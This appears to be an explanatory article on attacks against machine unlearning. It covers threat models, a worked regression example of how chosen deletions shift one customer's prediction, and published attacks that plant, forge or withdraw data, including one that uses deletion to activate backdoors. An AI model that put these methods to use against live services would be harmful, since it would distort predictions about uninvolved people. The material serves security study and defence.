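# Security attacks on machine unlearning: how deletion requests can change a model's predictions

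## What machine unlearning is, and why a deletion can change a prediction

Machine unlearning means changing a trained machine-learning model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. A model is essentially a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training sets so that the formula's predictions fit a collection of example records. Deleting a record from the database after training does not change the parameters, so the record still affects the model's predictions. Unlearning removes that effect. The data covered by a deletion request are called the forget set, and the remaining training data are called the retain set.

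A person who asks for a deletion can be an attacker, although most research on unlearning treats that person as the one who needs protection. A model's predictions about everyone, including people who never supplied any data, depend partly on its training records, so whoever chooses which records to delete has some influence over its later predictions. The affected prediction could be the price a regression model calculates for one customer or the label a classifier assigns to one photograph.

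### Why models have to forget

The most familiar reason is legal. In the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Article 17 Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* entitles people to have an organisation erase their personal data "without undue delay" on any of several grounds. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)* lists these grounds, which include cases where the data are no longer necessary for their original purpose, or where the person withdraws consent and no other lawful basis remains. Section 1798.105 of California's Civil Code, reproduced in the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Sec. 5. Consumers’ Right to Delete Personal Information*, similarly obliges a business to delete a consumer's information from its records on a "verifiable consumer request". The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California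 Consumer Privacy Act of 2018* (2024) also contains a right to correct inaccurate information, which matters for security because an attacker can request an edit as well as a removal.

These provisions concern personal data, and it is not obvious that a trained model contains any. Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels*, interpret the GDPR as also covering data inside a model that is derived from a person's records, and much of the unlearning literature starts from a similar interpretation.

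Providers also have their own reasons to unlearn data. Warnecke and colleagues point to text-completion systems that memorised credit card numbers from private emails, and to Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which repeated anti-semitic and racist content. *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) adds copyrighted material, and outdated or incorrect records in fields such as healthcare and navigation. *An Illusion of Unlearning* (2026) also lists repairing models trained on erroneous data as a use of unlearning. An attacker can use this last reason as a pretext, because a request to fix an incorrect record appears to help the provider.

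### What counts as success

The benchmark for unlearning is a model retrained from scratch on the retain set alone. Liu and colleagues define the goal of unlearning as producing a model that closely resembles it.

Neural networks are trained with random starting values and a random order of examples, so two training runs on identical data end with different parameters. A mismatch between one unlearned model and one retrained model is therefore little evidence that unlearning failed. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) defines unlearning as successful when training on a record and then unlearning it produces the same distribution of models as training without the record. Some simpler models, including ordinary linear regression in the usual case, have a single best fit, so for them the definition reduces to having the same parameters.

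Exact unlearning meets this standard by retraining all or part of the model without the forget set. Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing parameters to imitate retraining with less computation, but the resulting model can still differ somewhat from a retrained one.

### Five data points

A regression small enough to work by hand makes the machinery easier to follow. It has five training records, with one input x and one value y each:

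| x | y | Value on the fitted line | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.8 | −0.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.2 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5 | 5.4 | −0.4 |

A residual is a record's true value minus the value the regression predicts for it. Least squares picks the line with the smallest sum of squared residuals. The inputs average 4 and the values average 3. The products of each input's difference from 4 and its value's difference from 3 add up to 20, and the squared input differences add up to 50. The slope is therefore 20/50 = 0.4 and the intercept is 3 − 0.4 × 4 = 1.4, so the line is y = 1.4 + 0.4x.

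Suppose a new customer has x = 8. The model predicts 1.4 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.6. This input is the target sample, the one whose prediction an attacker wants to change. It lies in the wide gap between the fourth and fifth records, so there is no nearby training record to check the prediction against.

Two quantities from this fit recur in the unlearning formulas. The first is the gradient of a record's loss, where the loss measures how badly the model fits that record (here, half the squared residual). The gradient shows which way to move the parameters to make the loss rise fastest. For a straight line, it equals minus the residual, multiplied by 1 for the intercept and by x for the slope. The record at x = 4 has gradient (−1, −4), and the record at x = 10 has (0.4, 4). The gradients of all five records add up to zero in both components, which is what makes the line the best fit. After a record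 is removed, the remaining gradients generally no longer add up to zero, so the line has to move until they do.

The other quantity is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, which measures how sharply the loss curves as the parameters move. For this line it is

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 20 \\ 20 & 130 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose entries are the number of records, the sum of the inputs and the sum of their squares. The record at x = 10 supplies 100 of the 130, an early sign of its leverage, meaning how strongly its position lets it pull the line towards itself.

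### How providers unlearn

Full retraining is the plain method. The provider discards the old parameters and solves the training problem again on the retain set R:

$$\theta_R = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{z \in R} \ell(z, \theta),$$

where θ stands for the parameters, z for a record and ℓ for its loss. For five data points this takes a minute with a pencil. For a large network it can be very expensive, and Warnecke and colleagues note that the provider may not even have the old data any more, since privacy rules also limit how long an organisation may keep it.

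Bourtoule and colleagues reduce the retraining needed with SISA (Sharded, Isolated, Sliced and Aggregated) training. The provider splits the data into separate parts, called shards, and trains one model on each without passing anything between them. The prediction is the majority vote of these models. To delete a record, the provider retrains only the model whose shard contains it. Slicing shortens this retraining further. The provider adds each shard's data to training in stages and stores the parameters before each stage, so retraining can restart from the last stored state that the record had not yet affected. The method is exact because none of the parameters kept after the deletion ever depended on the deleted record.

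With 20 shards of 50 slices each, Bourtoule and colleagues processed 8 requests on a dataset of purchases 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and 18 requests on photographs of house numbers 2.45 times as fast. In both cases, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image collection, the speed-up was 1.36 times for 39 requests and top-5 accuracy fell by 19.45 points, though starting from an already trained network reduced the loss to about two points. The advantage also shrinks as requests accumulate. Bourtoule and colleagues found gains from sharding only while the number of requests was less than three times the number of shards, and Warnecke and colleagues calculate that about 150 deletions are enough to affect all 20 shards.

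A majority vote works for labels but makes little sense for numerical predictions such as prices. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) studied models that estimate counts and sums, and added the shard models' answers together instead of taking a vote. A sharded model that predicts prices or credit scores would need a different rule, such as averaging.

Approximate methods leave the data mostly alone and edit the parameters. Warnecke and colleagues derive a first-order update that covers edits and deletions together. If Z holds the original records, Z̃ their corrected versions and θ* the trained parameters, the unlearned parameters are

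$$\theta_u = \theta^* - \tau \Big( \sum_{\tilde z \in \tilde Z} \nabla \ell(\tilde z, \theta^*) - \sum_{z \in Z} \nabla \ell(z, \theta^*) \Big),$$

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss and the unlearning rate τ sets the size of the step. The provider has to tune τ by some outside measure of whether the data have really gone.

For a plain deletion Z̃ is empty, and the formula shrinks to a single step of gradient ascent on the forget set F:

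$$\theta_u = \theta^* + \tau \sum_{z \in F} \nabla \ell(z, \theta^*).$$

Training lowers the loss, and this step raises it on the records to be forgotten. NegGrad repeats the step. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2025), in *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that one step of the right size brings a linear classifier close to its retrained version, provided that the training inputs are nearly at right angles to one another. They prove a similar but weaker result for small two-layer networks. The right-angle condition is restrictive, and the five inputs above are far from meeting it because they all lie along one line.

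Gradient ascent is cruder in large language models. *Digital Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2024) describes the usual method, which flips the sign of the training loss on the text to be forgotten, and warns that the model can lose its language ability entirely. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) reports that NegGrad+, a variant that also lowers the loss on the retain set, is more stable.

The second-order update puts the inverse of the Hessian in place of the rate τ:

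$$\theta_u = \theta^* - H^{-1} \Big( \sum_{\tilde z \in \tilde Z} \nabla \ell(\tilde z, \theta^*) - \sum_{z \in Z} \nabla \ell(z, \theta^*) \Big).$$

This update needs no tuning, because the curvature of the loss sets both the length and the direction of the step. However, the loss must be twice differentiable and strictly convex (bowl-shaped, with one lowest point), and large Hessians are hard to invert. Warnecke and colleagues still ran the update in under a second for a linear model with about 2,000 parameters. For a recurrent network with 3.3 million parameters, they approximated the inverse, and the update took under 30 seconds.

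*Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) bases certified removal on nearly the same step, known as a one-step Newton update. Certified removal is a statistical guarantee that nobody can reliably tell the unlearned model from a retrained one. The paper computes the Hessian on the retain set only. For least squares, this makes the step exact, because the loss is quadratic and one step reaches the retrained line. With the Hessian of the full data, as in the formula above, the step is too short. For other models, the step leaves an error with either Hessian. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) considers models whose number of features p grows while the number of deletions stays fixed, and finds that the distance to the retrained parameters shrinks like p^−0.5 after one Newton step and like p^−1.5 after two.

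### The influence function

*Beyond Uniform Deletion* (2025) traces the second-order update to statistics, where statisticians looked for anomalous records by judging how far the fitted parameters would move without each one. Machine-learning researchers mostly know the update from *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017), which used it to look for the training records most responsible for a given prediction.

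An influence function is a first-order estimate of how a prediction or loss changes when one training record receives slightly more or less weight. Koh and Liang add a small extra weight ε to record z in the average training loss. With n records and H again the Hessian of the total loss, the parameters respond at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -\,n H^{-1} \nabla \ell(z, \theta^*).$$

Deleting the record means setting ε to −1/n, and the estimated change in the parameters is then H⁻¹∇ℓ(z, θ*), which is the second-order update for a single record. The chain rule carries the estimate through to anything that depends on the parameters. For the prediction f at a target sample x_t,

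$$\Delta f(x_t) \approx \nabla_\theta f(x_t, \theta^*)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla \ell(z, \theta^*).$$

Evaluating this formula for every record ranks single deletions by their estimated effect on one chosen prediction, without retraining. A provider can use the formula to carry out a deletion request, and an attacker who knows enough about the model and its data can use it to choose which deletions to request.

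The ranking's reliability depends on the model. Koh and Liang tested it on a logistic regression for handwritten digits, removing each of the 500 most influential records in turn and retraining. The predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual ones. But the derivation assumes a strictly convex loss, which deep networks do not have. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found that the estimates can be unreliable for those networks.

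### A promise about the removed data only

Full retraining, SISA and the parameter updates are all meant to produce the model that training on only the retain set would have produced. Reaching that model ensures that the removed data no longer affect it, but not that it predicts well, fairly or safely for any particular input. For example, a provider who refits the five-point line without one of its records fully meets the definition of unlearning, whatever the new line predicts at x = 8.

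The gap is easy to miss because the definition addresses a different concern. Bourtoule and colleagues describe unlearning as a game in which an honest service provider must convince a user that the data no longer affect the model. The game includes no check on the user's motives. In *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Deep Learning Models against Malicious Unlearning Attacks*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2023) replace the user with an attacker who poses as an ordinary data provider and crafts deletion requests so that the unlearned model misclassifies a chosen image, such as a stop sign.

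Better unlearning would not fix this problem. If retraining on the retain set produces a harmful prediction, an unlearning method that matches retraining more closely is more likely to produce it too. Approximate methods add another risk, because their predictions can differ from the retrained model's, and an attacker may be able to influence that error as well.

Attacks that change predictions mainly harm the people the model makes predictions about, while attacks that infer or reconstruct deleted data harm the person who asked for the deletion. For example, Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, recovered a deleted record almost perfectly by comparing a linear regression before and after full retraining. Other attacks try to recover knowledge that was not fully removed. Unlearning by gradient ascent, for instance, leaves a language model's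 internal representations largely intact, according to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026).

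## Who can attack a deletion service, and with what means

A threat model is a written account of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. An operator needs one before reading any attack result, because an attack that requires the model's parameters is no immediate danger to a service that outsiders can only query. Liu and colleagues start by distinguishing people who contribute training data, people who are allowed to submit deletion requests, and people who use the model for predictions. One person can hold all three roles, and an attacker who does is usually stronger.

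### The goal and the request form

The attacker may want to change a single prediction. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *FedMUA*, imagine several banks that train a shared credit-rating model by federated learning, in which each bank keeps its own records and sends only model updates to a central server. One bank submits malicious requests so that another bank's customer drops from a high rating to a low one. It also wants everyone else's rating to stay the same, since widespread changes would reveal the attack. *Unlearning Attacks for Regression Learning* studies attacks with the same kind of goal for a numerical prediction.

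Other attackers have broader goals. *Unlearn and Burn* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tries to ruin a classifier's accuracy, either overall or on one class of images. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) uses deletion to activate a backdoor, a hidden rule that responds to a trigger in the input. In *Towards Unveiling Predictive Uncertainty Vulnerabilities* (2025), the attacker makes the model too confident or too hesitant about chosen inputs, which could matter where staff review only low-confidence cases. Some attackers may only want to raise the provider's computing bill.

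The request form limits what an attacker can ask for. The narrowest form accepts only a reference to a stored record, so nobody can submit altered data, but the requester still chooses which records are deleted. A form that accepts corrections lets an attacker edit records. Chen and colleagues' attacker changes the features of a few of its own records this way.

The widest form of access lets the requester upload the forget set. Huang and colleagues note that unlearning algorithms assume this upload comes from the training set, and they attack services that don't check this. Users of language models often have to supply the text they want forgotten. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) treats this as a security problem and proposes that the user name only the subject and the provider find the text.

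A deletion service is safer if it accepts only requests to delete genuine training records, but it can still be attacked. *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning* (2026) attacks models that write out their reasoning before answering, and finds that crafted text generally works better than genuine training records chosen for their influence. However, *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes an attack that uses only legitimate requests to damage a language model's knowledge of a subject that none of them mention.

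### Planted data

Liu and colleagues divide malicious requests into direct attacks, which need no preparation, and preconditioned attacks, in which the attacker plants data before training. They assume that the data in a direct attack come from outside the training set, which leaves out an attacker who plants nothing and picks harmful combinations of genuine records. A better classification would record separately whether the attacker planted anything and whether the requested records are genuine.

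Planted data can look harmless. In *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the attacker contributes a few records that condense the information in many. These records improve the model, so automatic poisoning detectors accept them. The attacker then asks the provider to delete them. The request also passes a hash check, in which the provider compares a short digital fingerprint of the submitted data with those of its training records.

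### Knowledge

*How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* (Jasiorski, Klonowski and Woźniak, 2025) sorts attackers by their access to the system. A system-agnostic attacker has no access. An output-aware attacker can see the model's answers to chosen inputs (black-box access). A parameter-aware attacker can read the parameters before and after unlearning (white-box access). Knowledge of the training data is separate from system access. An attacker may know none, some or all of the data, or be able to add to it. This distinction is useful because a customer can know their own records perfectly without knowing anything about the model.

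Attacks described as "black-box" can still require considerable access. Huang and colleagues' black-box attacker never sees the model's parameters but learns its loss on the retain set after the provider unlearns each candidate forget set. A real service would have to carry out many trial deletions and reveal the results. Chen and colleagues also describe their attack as black-box, which is hard to reconcile with their account of federated training, where every client downloads the shared model.

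An attacker without such access can design the attack on a substitute model. Huang and colleagues trained their own network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, designed forget sets against it, and used them against a separately trained network of the same type. Accuracy on the retain set fell by 48 percentage points on average with forget sets of ten images, but by less than four points with sets of 100. Using the same type of network probably helped the attack transfer.

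### Budget and collusion

Deletion budgets given as percentages can be compared directly only if they are percentages of the same total. Chen and colleagues report 80% success with 0.3% malicious requests, but that is a share of one client's records and does not convert directly to a share of all the banks' data. Ma and colleagues use at most 1% of the whole training set and report accuracy losses of up to 50%. They say that an earlier attack, in *A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?* (2023), needs 2,000 crafted images, half of one class, to heavily damage that class. An operator would have a fair chance of noticing that many images.

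Collusion matters mostly because it gives the attacker information. Ma and colleagues consider an attacker who works with a model developer and so learns the whole training set, one who works with a few other users and learns part of it, and one who works alone.

*Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (Cianfarani and Cohen, 2026) calculates how much knowing the training set can help an attacker. It compares colluding requesters, who know the whole training set, with individuals who must each decide from their own record and the model alone. In one example, the population has two equally common groups, and the model memorises each group's label. The requesters may delete half the expected number of training records. The model's error rises only if a whole group is deleted, and each group has about an even chance of being small enough for that. Colluding requesters can check the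 size of both groups, so they succeed about three times in four, while individuals have to guess which group to delete and succeed half the time. Collusion therefore makes the expected harm 1.5 times as large.

Cianfarani and Cohen also ask whether requesters can do more harm by watching the model change between deletions. They cannot if the provider retrains in full and the requesters know all the data, because the final model then depends only on which records were deleted. For individuals, Cianfarani and Cohen found a case in which watching raised the expected harm by about 6%. These results measure overall error in a deliberately simple model, so they do not show how much watching would strengthen an attack on one customer's price.

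Published attacks combine these assumptions in different ways:

| Attack kind | Goal | What the attacker requests | Planted data | Knowledge used | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influential deletions in regression | One numerical prediction | Deletion of influential records | No | Which records influence the target | *Unlearning Attacks for Regression Learning* |
| Harmful selection | Overall accuracy | Deletion of genuine records | No | Effect of candidate selections | Huang and colleagues |
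| Edited records | One person's classification | Unlearning of altered features | No | Own records and the target; described as black-box | Chen and colleagues |
| Forged request | Overall accuracy or one class | Unlearning of uploaded data | No | Parameters, or loss after unlearning | Huang and colleagues |
| Contribute and withdraw | Overall accuracy | Deletion of the attacker's own records | Yes, helpful records | All, part or none of the other training data | Ma and colleagues |
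| Poison and camouflage | One misclassification | Deletion of the camouflage | Yes | Network type and training procedure | Earlier work described by Ma and colleagues |
| Backdoor activation | Any input with the trigger | Deletion of clean data | Yes | Which records suppress the trigger | *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* |
| Collateral forgetting | Knowledge of an unnamed subject | Legitimate requests about other subjects | No | No prior access to training data or parameters | *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* |

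### Measuring the effect

For a classifier, the usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model gives the target sample the wrong label the attacker wanted. The count should include only targets that the model classified correctly beforehand. The rate does not capture attacks on the model's confidence, which can leave the label unchanged.

For a regression, prediction deviation gives the relative change in the output for the target sample x_t:

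$$\text{prediction deviation} = \frac{f_{\text{after}}(x_t) - f_{\text{before}}(x_t)}{f_{\text{before}}(x_t)}.$$

Keeping the sign shows whether a price went up or down. If the original prediction is close to zero, even trivial changes make the ratio very large, so the absolute change is more informative.

In the five-point regression, the prediction at x = 8 is 4.6. Deleting the record at x = 4 and refitting the line gives y = 1.15 + 0.4x, so the prediction falls to 4.35. The deviation is −0.25/4.6, or about −5.4%.

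Neither measure covers harm to other predictions. Chen and colleagues therefore treat success on the target and unchanged predictions for everyone else as two separate goals. When Huang and colleagues attack one class, they keep the accuracy loss on the other classes below 10%. Their headline figures for accuracy loss are the largest found across a range of attack settings, so they estimate the effect of a well-tuned attack rather than a typical one.

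### Two comparisons

An attack should do more damage than deleting the same number of records at random. *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?* (2026) explains that random deletion is usually mild because the deleted records are statistically like fresh data, so a retrained model should do about as well on them as on any new input. Cianfarani and Cohen note that researchers often test unlearning methods on random forget sets. Good results on random sets are weak evidence of how a method handles deliberately chosen ones. Huang and colleagues examined 3,000 random selections of genuine images for each forget-set size. When they unlearned with gradient ascent, a harmful selection of ten images produced a 30.9% error rate on the retain set, compared with 3.8% for a normal selection.

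Comparison with random deletions can also show that an unlearning method fails without any attacker. Jasiorski and colleagues tested the Fisher update, an approximate method that adds scaled noise to a deep network's parameters. After they removed a random 5% of the training data, accuracy on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10 fell to about 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes. Models retrained from scratch lost almost no accuracy even after random deletions of 30%.

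The other comparison is full retraining on the same request. Let f₀ be the original prediction for the target, f_u the prediction after the provider's unlearning method, and f_R the prediction after full retraining. Then

$$f_u - f_0 = (f_R - f_0) + (f_u - f_R).$$

The first bracket is the effect of losing the data, and the second is the unlearning algorithm's error. The attack's effect comes from the data if it survives retraining, and from the algorithm if it does not.

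For the record at x = 4, the second-order update with the full-data Hessian lowers the intercept by 0.2 and leaves the slope unchanged, so the prediction becomes 4.4. Of the total change of −0.2, −0.25 comes from the data and +0.05 from the algorithm. Retraining would therefore also lower the prediction, by slightly more than the approximate method does.

Jasiorski and colleagues deleted the 25 handwritten digits with the worst output scores. The retrained model was still 98.7% accurate, while a representative model unlearned with an approximate influence-function update was 11.7% accurate, so the unlearning algorithm caused nearly all of the damage. Because neural-network training is partly random, a test on a single target sample needs several retrained models. Otherwise, one unlucky run could be mistaken for a successful attack.

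For some attacks, the design determines what happens if the provider retrains without the deleted data. A forged request asks for the removal of data that were never in the training set, so retraining changes nothing and the attack fails. When an attacker adds poison and camouflage and then requests deletion of the camouflage, retraining leaves the poison in place and the planned error appears. If an attacker contributes helpful records and then withdraws them, retraining gives the model that the provider would have had without them. The provider loses the benefit of those records but avoids the extra damage that approximate unlearning can do.

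Deleting some selections of genuine records can still cause harm even with retraining. Huang and colleagues found that under exact unlearning, the choice of records mattered more when the forget set was large.

### How close the experiments are to real services

An operator may not run an unlearning algorithm. It could erase the record from its database and leave it out of the next scheduled training run. Forged requests then have no effect, but planted data and well-chosen deletions can still affect the new model. The operator could also filter the model's outputs to hide certain answers. This leaves the parameters unchanged, so a deletion cannot shift unrelated predictions through them. Attacks on approximate unlearning matter only if the operator edits a trained model in response to requests.

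There is little evidence on what operators do. In 2024, Huang and colleagues considered the immediate risk low because providers had not yet widely deployed machine unlearning. In 2026, Cianfarani and Cohen wrote that the methods were "not yet suitable for large-scale deployments". Both are researchers' judgements rather than counts of how many companies retrain, filter or unlearn.

Demand for deletion is easier to document. Ma and colleagues cite millions of requests within five years for Google Search to remove web addresses from its results, although delisting a page does not require unlearning a model. According to *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021), the UK's Information Commissioner's Office addressed deletion requests for machine-learning models in draft guidance in 2020.

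Huang and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, Ma and colleagues, and Jasiorski and colleagues all tested their attacks on research datasets, and none of them documents an attack on a live service. Experiments also tend to isolate the attacker's requests. Jasiorski and colleagues point out that a large service would process them alongside requests from ordinary users, which could add to the damage or weaken the attack. They leave open which effect is stronger.

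## How deletions change a regression model's prediction for a chosen input

In ordinary linear regression, an exact formula gives the effect of a deletion on any prediction. Both an attacker planning a deletion request and an operator deciding whether to honour it can therefore calculate its effect in advance. The records whose deletion does the most damage often look ordinary in the fitted model.

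### The deletion formula

Write each input as a vector that starts with a 1 for the intercept, so that the record at x = 10 becomes (1, 10), and stack these vectors as the rows of a matrix X. The Hessian H of the total loss is then XᵀX. Least squares has the convenient property that the prediction at a target x_t is a weighted sum of the training values:

$$f(x_t) = \sum_i a_i y_i, \qquad a_i = x_t^{\top} H^{-1} x_i.$$

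The weight a_i measures how closely record i is aligned with the target. If the record's value rises by one unit, the target's prediction rises by a_i.

The leave-one-out residual d_i is record i's true value minus the prediction at x_i from a line fitted to the other records. Deleting the record has the same effect as moving its value onto that line, because a record already on the line fitted to the others doesn't change it. Deletion is therefore equivalent to lowering the record's value by d_i, which changes the target's prediction by −a_i d_i.

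It remains to find d_i without refitting. The same argument applies to the prediction at x_i itself, where the weight is the record's leverage, h_i = x_iᵀH⁻¹x_i. Deletion changes that prediction by −h_i d_i. If e_i is the ordinary residual, then d_i = e_i + h_i d_i, so d_i = e_i/(1 − h_i). The change in the target's prediction is

$$\Delta f(x_t) = -\,\frac{a_i\, e_i}{1 - h_i}.$$

The effect of deleting a record therefore depends on its alignment with the chosen input, its residual and its leverage. Alignment determines how much the record's effect on the fit changes the prediction for that input, and it can be positive, negative or close to zero. A model fitted without the record would predict the record's value with some error, and the residual is the part of that error that remains when the record is included. Leverage determines how much of the error including the record removes, because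 a record with high leverage pulls the fitted line towards itself and so ends up with a small residual.

Leverage lies between 0 and 1, and the leverages of all the records add up to the number of parameters. In a regression with 20 parameters and 10,000 records, the average leverage is 0.002. Individual records can still have high leverage, especially in rare categories. If a model has a separate yes-or-no column for each postcode and only two records come from one postcode, each of those two records has a leverage of at least one half. If a postcode has only one record, that record has a leverage of 1, and the formula divides by zero because the remaining data do not determine the postcode's coefficient.

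### Single deletions at x = 8

In the five-point regression, record i has leverage h_i = 1/5 + (x_i − 4)²/50, and its alignment with the target at x = 8 is 1/5 + 4(x_i − 4)/50. The last column below gives the second-order update computed with the full-data Hessian, which omits the division by 1 − h_i.

| Record to delete | Residual | Leverage | Alignment | Change after retraining | Change after one update |
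|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −0.8 | 0.38 | −0.04 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| (2, 2) | −0.2 | 0.28 | 0.04 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| (3, 3) | 0.4 | 0.22 | 0.12 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| (4, 4) | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.25 | −0.20 |
| (10, 5) | −0.4 | 0.92 | 0.68 | +3.40 | +0.27 |

Deleting (10, 5) raises the prediction from 4.6 to 8.0, a deviation of 74%. The other four records lie exactly on the line y = x, so the refitted model predicts 10 at x = 10. The deleted record's leave-one-out residual is therefore −5, although its ordinary residual is only −0.4. The record at x = 4 has the largest ordinary residual of the five, but deleting it lowers the prediction by only 0.25.

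A requester who chose records by the size of their residuals would miss (10, 5), the record whose deletion changes the prediction most. Cianfarani and Cohen simulate classifier users who always ask to delete the record with the highest loss under the current model. Applied to the five points, with a refit after each deletion, the same rule removes (4, 4), then (3, 3), then (2, 2). After these three deletions, the prediction is 4.11, about 11% lower than at the start, and (10, 5) is still in the data.

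The correct price may still be 8.0, since a repair and an attack can change the prediction by the same amount. If someone mistyped the value at x = 10, deleting the record repairs the model. If the true relationship flattens out at high x, the deletion removes the only evidence of the flattening.

### Deleting several records

For a set T of records, the same reasoning gives a matrix version. Let X_T hold the inputs of the records in T and e_T their residuals. Then

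$$\Delta f(x_t) = -\,x_t^{\top} H^{-1} X_T^{\top} \left( I - X_T H^{-1} X_T^{\top} \right)^{-1} e_T.$$

The matrix in brackets replaces 1 − h_i. The diagonal of X_T H⁻¹X_Tᵀ holds the leverages, and its other entries measure how strongly each deleted record affects the model's prediction at another. Because of these other entries, the effects of single deletions don't simply add up. Deleting (3, 3) and (4, 4) together lowers the prediction by 0.40, while their separate effects add up to 0.31, because when only one is deleted, the other offsets part of the change.

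*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) compares three ways to estimate the effect of removing a set of records. The ordinary influence function uses the Hessian of the full data and adds up the records' effects. A Newton step uses the Hessian of the remaining data and, for least squares, reproduces the matrix formula exactly. The rescaled influence function, the paper's new method, multiplies each record's influence by 1/(1 − h_i) before adding. It is exact for one deletion in least squares but ignores interactions between deletions. For the pair above, the ordinary influence function predicts a fall of 0.25 and the rescaled version predicts 0.31.

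The tests used logistic regressions that sorted images, emails and sounds into two classes, and removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training records. The ordinary influence function typically underestimated the effect of removal, while the rescaled one stayed close to the result of refitting. The two estimates differed most when a model had nearly as many features as records, or more. One dataset has 2,048 features and 1,800 records. In such models, many records can have high leverage, not only a few outliers. Strong regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, made the two estimates agree, because the penalty then supplies much of the curvature and no single record contributes much to it.

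An attacker can use estimates that are too small, as long as they rank the records correctly. For the target at x = 8 the ranking is correct, since the two change columns in the table put the records in the same order. For a customer at x = 4 it is wrong. The influence function ranks (4, 4) first, with an estimated change of −0.20, and gives (10, 5) only +0.08, but refitting the model shows that the actual changes are −0.25 and +1.0. Rubinstein and Hopkins explain why the ranking is usually right: if most records have a similar rescaling factor, omitting that factor shrinks their estimates by about the same proportion. They also found a case, a model separating cats from dogs, where the ordinary influence function put the sets of records in the wrong order. An auditor who screens deletion requests with the influence function could therefore approve the one that changes the prediction most.

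### How much of the change the provider's algorithm delivers

If the provider applies the second-order update with the full-data Hessian instead of retraining, the request to delete (10, 5) moves the prediction from 4.6 to 4.87. Retraining would move it to 8.0. For a single deletion in least squares, one such update produces a fraction 1 − h_i of the retraining effect, whatever the target, where h_i is the deleted point's leverage. The leverage here is 0.92, so the update produces 8% of the effect.

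This apparent protection is a failure to unlearn, because the record that someone asked the provider to forget still has 92% of its former influence on the model. The protection may also be temporary. If the provider erases the record from its database and refits the model some months later, the prediction jumps to 8.0 without any new request, and staff will probably look for the cause in recent events rather than in the old deletion request.

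Repeating the update closes the gap slowly if the provider recalculates the gradient on the retain set each time but keeps the old Hessian, because each step multiplies the remaining error by h_i. For (10, 5), 90% of the change takes 28 steps. With the retain set's Hessian or the rescaling factor, one step is enough. Both take little computation for a linear model, and a provider who wants to honour deletions should use one of them, even though the attack then has its full effect.

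Gradient ascent can weaken the effects of deletions and also change their relative size and direction. One step at an unlearning rate of 0.01 raises the prediction by 0.32 for the deletion of (10, 5) and lowers it by 0.33 for (4, 4). These effects are about equal in size, but under retraining the first is more than thirteen times the second. For (1, 1), the step raises the prediction by 0.07, while retraining lowers it by 0.05. An attacker who plans with the exact formula could therefore pick the wrong record against a provider who uses gradient ascent, and testing an attack against one unlearning algorithm is little guide to how it would work against another.

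### What the attacker has to know

An attacker who wants to use the formula already knows the input and true value of their own record. If they can query the model with that input, they can calculate the residual from its prediction. If they also know the target customer's features, only H is missing. H depends on the number of training records and on the averages, variances and correlations of their inputs, so the attacker can estimate it from any similar collection of data.

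The accuracy of such an estimate depends on sample size. In *Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics*, Fisher, Liu and colleagues use Cook and Weisberg's 1982 influence formula and bound the difference between a record's influence in a sample and its influence in the whole population. Under assumptions that common regression models meet, the squared difference shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of records. An attacker with a large sample from the same population should therefore get estimates similar to those from a large training set. However, the assumptions rule out very heavy-tailed data, and the influence of a record with extreme leverage depends on the particular sample it is in. An attacker with substitute data would find it hard to know that (10, 5) has no other records near it in the training data.

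Ownership restricts the attacker more. Only the owner of (10, 5), or someone who can impersonate or persuade the owner, can request its deletion. The owners of the other four records, even acting together, have very little control over the price at x = 8 as long as (10, 5) stays in the data.

### The forerunner: adding records to a regression

Researchers studied poisoning attacks on regression, which add harmful records to the training data, before anyone studied attacks that delete records. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues describe their paper *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018) as the first systematic study of poisoning in linear regression. They attacked ordinary least squares and three regularised variants, using data on drug doses, loan interest rates and house prices.

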